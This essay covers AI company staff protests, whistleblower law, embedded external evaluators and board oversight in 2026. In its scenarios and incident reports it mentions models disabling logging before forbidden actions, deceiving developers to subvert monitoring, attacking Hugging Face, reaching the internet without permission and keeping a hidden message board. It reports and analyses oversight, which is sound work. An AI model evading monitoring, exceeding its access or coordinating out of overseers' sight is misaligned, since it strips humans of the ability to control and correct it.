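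Fortune (2026) reported that Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the Pentagon agreement. Like the researcher who opposed advertising, she made her objection public by resigning. A public resignation can inform customers and politicians, but OpenAI can no longer keep the person who left by changing its plans. Changing them could still help it keep others who seem likely to follow.

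### DeepMind's union campaign

Some DeepMind employees began organising a union in February 2025, after Google dropped its weapons pledge, because they wanted a more permanent say in company decisions. In May 2026 the Communication Workers Union (CWU) said that 98% of its members at DeepMind had backed a bid for recognition, in a vote that did not include all staff. Recognition would require management to negotiate with the union.

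The organisers want Google to stop supplying AI to the American and Israeli militaries, restore the pledge and create an independent ethics body. They also want individual employees to have the right to refuse work on moral grounds. Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to mediated talks, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).

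The talks produced no agreement. On 12 November the CWU and a second union, Unite, asked Britain's Central Arbitration Committee to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which cited *Wired*. A CWU official accused management of treating the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides.

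Google is letting a different union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices because a new law gives unions access to workplaces, according to Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*. But winning the ballot might still give staff no say over military contracts. DeepMind argues that staff can bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay, reports Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*. This argument has some force because compulsory bargaining in Britain traditionally covers only pay, hours and holidays unless the employer agrees to more. A demand for the right to refuse certain projects is at least closer to an ordinary condition of employment than a demand to cancel a contract.

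The campaign has already helped to change Google's approach to a smaller issue, the wording of staff contracts. When Liguori resigned, she published her employment contract, which banned her from criticising DeepMind for life. Google said it did not apply the restriction to former employees and had already changed the contracts of new recruits, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind*. By December, Google was also considering changing existing contracts. Steinhorn, whose newsletter is sympathetic to the union, attributed this to Liguori's campaign.

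### Why did the Maven protest succeed?

The share of staff who sign doesn't by itself explain why some campaigns succeed. The 2024 DeepMind letter had the support of about the same share of DeepMind's staff as the Maven petition had of Google's, but Google ignored the letter. The petition's 4,000 signatories could make managers across the whole company worry about resignations and recruitment, which the letter's 200 could not.

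Google's potential losses from giving way to staff were probably more important. The agreement it signed in 2026 was bigger than the one it had dropped in 2018, and by then the Pentagon had shown that it would punish a supplier for refusing. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar terms, so Google also risked losing work to competitors. In the game described earlier, the contract was now worth more points, so staff needed a bigger threat to change the company's decision.

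Dean might have been valuable enough to make that threat. He left Google in August to start a company with three colleagues, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), so he had somewhere else to go. Turner thinks Dean never threatened to leave over the agreement, but he wasn't present for Dean's conversations with Pichai and hasn't disclosed what Dean told him privately. Turner praised Dean for leaving but acknowledged that no public evidence connects the departure to the Pentagon.

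To succeed, staff campaigns usually also need executives to agree with them, or at least to disagree with each other. Hassabis had signed the 2018 pledge too, but by 2026 he supported defence work. Anthropic's chief executive refused the Pentagon's terms himself, so employees didn't need to campaign. The Maven protesters succeeded without an ally among the top executives, but they were asking for a much smaller concession.

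Publicity seems to work best when a company can easily fix what embarrassed it. Google could rewrite a contract clause with very little difficulty. The letters about military work received far more attention, but accepting their demands would have meant a fight with the US government.

The job market matters because it determines how many employees can afford to leave, and people who fear for their jobs are less likely to risk them over someone else's contract. Current and former Google employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their bargaining power. In July 2026 more than 4,500 Google employees signed a petition for better protection against layoffs, about seven times as many as signed the letter to Pichai, according to TechNews' *Google 員工總部集會抗議，4,500 人連署要皮查伊給就業保障* (2026).

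Frontier researchers have more bargaining power. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years and that it worries about losing people. Union supporters there want to organise now, before AI can do enough of their work to make them replaceable. But some staff have contracts that bar them from joining a competitor for up to a year, which makes their threat to leave less credible.

One clear victory in six campaigns doesn't give a reliable success rate, because the campaigns involve the same few companies, many of the same people and nearly the same demand. The press also misses objections raised quietly, whether they worked or failed. Turner mentions that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review, and a manager who drops a plan because two engineers dislike it may never tell anyone.

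### Should staff decide?

Hassabis told employees in January 2026, "It's incumbent on us to work with democratically elected governments", according to Claw Times, which cites a recording of the meeting. Fortune reported that Altman objected to companies abandoning democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. A Google spokeswoman said in April that the company still opposed domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight.

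Voters can remove a government, and shareholders or directors can sometimes remove an executive, but nobody elected the 600 people who signed the letter to Pichai, and they were a small minority of Google's staff. If employees can veto a military contract they consider wrong, another group of employees could veto one that most voters and most of their colleagues support.

Turner replies that "lawful" is a weak limit because legislators wrote surveillance laws before AI could analyse so much data. He also argues that Google could have worked with the government and still set conditions. Suppliers often refuse business or negotiate terms, and a government can normally buy elsewhere. Management's argument becomes stronger if every capable supplier refuses, because the suppliers' staff would then be deciding what the country's armed forces could use. "We Will Not Be Divided" asked for this kind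 of joint refusal, urging Google and OpenAI to stand with Anthropic.

The argument is much weaker against the union's demand for a right to refuse work on moral grounds, because Google's executives could grant this right and still sign the contract, assigning willing employees to it. That would be harder with Gemini than with Maven, since almost everyone who improves Gemini contributes to its military use.

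## What would give boards and staff reliable information and safe ways to object?

Google's staff had to argue against a military agreement without being able to read it, and in 2023 OpenAI's directors had to supervise safety reviews they could not check. Whistleblower laws, outside assessors and independent reports to directors could all get information out without managers deciding who receives it. Most of these remedies are less than a year old at frontier AI companies, so we know more about their terms than about their effect on decisions.

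### What employees can legally report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier AI developers from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who reports a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025), which reproduces part of the statute, sets the threshold for such a risk at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. According to the text on FindLaw, the employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem, but the list doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators.

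LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee is protected when reporting a breach of the law, but only covered employees are protected when reporting a danger that involves no breach. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI considers this definition ambiguous, so some staff may not know whether they are covered until a court decides.

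Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, they must send monthly updates to the employee who filed a report. At least quarterly, they must also share reports and their responses with officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in the report. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) notes that directors receive summaries. The company prepares these, so managers could still make a serious warning sound routine.

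An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the court can award legal fees if the employee wins, according to the California Legislature. Once the employee shows that their report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

| Law | Who can report what | To whom | Penalties and remedies | Status in December 2026 |
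|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Any employee: breaches. Covered employees: catastrophic dangers too | Attorney general, federal authority, certain managers and colleagues | Up to $1 million per breach by a large developer; employees can sue | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | No whistleblower provisions | Not applicable | Up to $1 million for a first violation, more for later ones | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
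| Illinois SB 315 | Covered employees: broadly as in California | Internal channel; attorney general's hotline | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; audits start in 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work | Internal channel or public authorities; the public in limited cases | Member states set penalties for retaliation | Protection in force since August 2026 |
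| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors: breaches, security weaknesses and unaddressed dangers | Managers, federal agencies, Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages | Proposed only |

The New York date and first fine come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The New York act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). However, section 740 of New York's Labor Law already protects employees in any industry who tell a supervisor or public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. According to Carahsoft, a government technology supplier, only the attorney general can enforce the new Illinois act, so an employee who wants to sue would have to rely on other laws.

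The EU AI Act applies the EU's general whistleblower directive to breaches of the act. A US federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would give staff in every state the same protection.

### An employee who sees a danger but no breach

Suppose an engineer at a Californian company works on making models run faster, not on safety. The engineer notices that a model used internally sometimes switches off a logging tool before doing something its instructions forbid. The company has followed its published safety framework.

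If the engineer reports only the danger, SB 53 probably offers no protection, because the engineer isn't a covered employee. A colleague who tests models for loss of control could make a protected report of the same evidence to the attorney general, given reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific, substantial and large enough to meet the law's definition. A general fear about where AI is heading wouldn't qualify. The engineer's best option may therefore be to take the evidence to that colleague.

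If the episode counts as a critical safety incident, the company must report it to the state within 15 days. Failing to do so breaks the law, and the engineer can report that breach with protection. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines such incidents to include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. But the company classifies the incident first, and the engineer may not have access to the records that would show it was serious.

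The same engineer would have a better case in New York, where section 740 doesn't depend on the employee's job. The federal bill would also help, because it covers a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. In the EU, the directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger could itself be a breach.

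SB 53 protects employees who report to a short list of recipients, which partly addresses Joshua Achiam's 2024 objection about safety staff revealing secrets. A report to the attorney general is much less likely to help a competitor or someone building a weapon than a post on X. But a state lawyer may struggle to judge evidence about a model's behaviour, and the law doesn't clearly protect an employee who takes that evidence to an expert at METR instead. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI told him it dismissed him for how he communicated with METR. Even if that was the reason, SB 53 might not have protected him.

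There is little evidence yet that these laws protect anyone in practice. No published ruling has tested SB 53's protection for people who report dangers, and Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI concerns a dismissal in September 2025, before the law took effect.

### What will the Illinois audits check?

From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York requires. The auditor checks the company's compliance with the state's AI safety law and assesses its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Each company must also have a safety framework that covers internal governance and risks from models it uses only internally, according to LegiScan's bill summary, *IL SB0315*. An auditor could therefore check whether people in the company passed on warnings as its framework requires.

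Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says that the auditor and the company can't have a financial interest in each other, and that the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the company has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a "high-level summary". The company therefore keeps considerable control over how much the public learns.

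An audit of this sort works best when a company has made specific promises. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause alone, so an auditor could hardly fault it for continuing. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that talk of auditing is getting ahead of the science, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to do well on the test. Cotra wants companies to publish more of their evidence so that researchers can develop standards.

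Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial solution, in which a developer would make specific safety claims and outside evaluators would try to verify or disprove them. The evaluators would have something definite to check, though they may still disagree about what evidence is enough.

### Anthropic lets METR in

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and the company started with METR the next month. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. METR's staff can examine such information and publish their conclusions.

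EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace. A Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, says they have nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analyses.

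In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written under this arrangement, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic judges its own thresholds, so a second opinion from people who have seen the private evidence is valuable.

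The public also learned how Anthropic's private account differed from its published one. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that an overall speed-up of more than two seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement wasn't false, but it sounded more certain than the private one.

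Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind the conclusions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was still able to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected its findings.

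The smaller *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), conducted under older terms, had the opposite problem because it relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it redacted nothing. Evaluators who see more confidential information will probably have more that they can't publish, so readers will have to rely more on the evaluators' judgement, though that judgement will also be better informed.

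### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI's November 2026 agreements are narrower. Apollo Research has six people at the company for four months to look for attempts by models to subvert their safeguards, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will assess misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will examine models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review the company's alignment tests for six weeks from early December.

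Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms. Transluce can read models' raw chains of thought, but its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can request more access, which OpenAI can approve or refuse, and it will publish a record of those decisions.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Broad access, close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | A separate assignment for each organisation; OpenAI can decline Transluce's requests for more access |
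| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information; METR can disclose that this happened and whether it mattered | OpenAI can request redactions; Apollo Research and Transluce can explain how these affected their conclusions |
| Publication | METR publishes its assessments and Anthropic has no veto | The assessors publish, but Transluce can't report results about models OpenAI uses only internally |
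| Termination | Anthropic promised ongoing access, but no law requires it to continue | Transluce's pilot ends after six weeks and Apollo Research's after four months |

Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the pilots but argued that they fall short of Altman's 12 September promise of employee-like access. OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

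The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research points out that the behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so tests of a finished model could not have caught it. Transluce can study at least one internal model, but the public won't learn what it finds.

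OpenAI has also restricted what the assessors can publish from conversations with employees. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo Research's condition that it can't use what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can disclose the refusal. This condition keeps out mistaken gossip, but probably also some accurate criticism of OpenAI. Employees also need to know what they may say, which the three researchers OpenAI dismissed had asked it to clarify.

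### Can assessors keep secrets and stay independent?

Every additional person with access could leak a valuable training method or a dangerous test result, and attackers have already targeted METR's systems. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key for using public models in March, and that others tried and failed to reach internal data in May through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near-misses and increased its security spending.

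*How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes METR's six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved have access to the most sensitive information, and they refer to it by codenames. Having evaluators work on the company's own devices should further reduce the risk of leaks. These precautions make that risk manageable, but they also make it harder for evaluators to consult colleagues elsewhere.

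Dependence on the company is harder to avoid. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR has too few staff and only as much authority as Anthropic chooses to give it. It also quotes METR's admission that some METR staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic published its terms, and METR's disagreement over the early warning threshold is some evidence that it will contradict Anthropic. But METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, so we don't yet know how either would behave if METR concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to release.

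Transluce is taking no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and had to approve the staff Transluce sent. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign for Goodfire's independence, but an assessor that might later sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Illinois's ban on financial interests would not remove assessors' social ties to a company or their need for its permission to return.

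An assessor that works with several companies depends less on any one of them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. A company that later refused access would stand out.

Assessments can also come too late. METR published its view of Anthropic's July models on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date the assessment covered. Waiting that long before every release would be very expensive, and competitors might not wait. Assessors who could examine a training run in progress might be able to warn executives or directors before the next decision.

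### Reports that managers can't filter

OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce may help directors more than the public. The Safety and Security Committee will get Transluce's complete findings, including anything OpenAI removes from the published version. Transluce must first raise disagreements about access with its contact at OpenAI, but can then escalate them to executives and the committee and, if that isn't enough, approach the committee directly. Executives can still influence which evidence Transluce sees, but they can't soften its conclusions before directors read them.

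A board could go further and hire its own technical advisers, with the right to inspect records and question staff. The friendly-boards model predicts that a chief executive will volunteer less information to a strict board, but these advisers could obtain it themselves. They would need enough time inside the company to learn which records to request, and a contract that only the board could end. An adviser who hopes to be hired by management later would have much the same conflict of interest as an outside assessor.

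Safety staff know the records better than any adviser. But going to directors can be risky for them, as Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of being warned over his security memo suggests. SB 53 doesn't list directors among the people an employee can safely tell, although a court might count a director as someone with authority over the employee. Regular private meetings between the committee and safety staff would make these conversations part of the job, so an employee would no longer have to go around a manager to warn the board.

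Directors could also require that the committee be notified automatically of certain incidents, such as a model reaching the internet without permission. This need not slow the response, because staff could stop the model without waiting for the committee. Such a rule would also have made it easy to answer Senator Blumenthal's question in September about when OpenAI's committee had learned of the summer's breaches.

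But if the rule covered every alert, directors would soon stop reading them. Even METR and Redwood's investigators used AI to help them analyse the records of one incident. A part-time board can't do that every month, so somebody has to decide which incidents are minor. That person would then have the power the rule was supposed to remove.

An adviser could check those decisions by reading a random sample, so that managers can't predict which records will be read. Suppose staff class 5,000 incidents as minor, but 50 of them, or 1%, are serious. If the adviser reads 100, the chance of finding at least one serious incident is about 63%. If the adviser reads 300, it is about 95%. Finding one would be enough reason to examine more. But the adviser can only sample recorded incidents, so this check would have missed the models' message board at OpenAI until employees discovered it.
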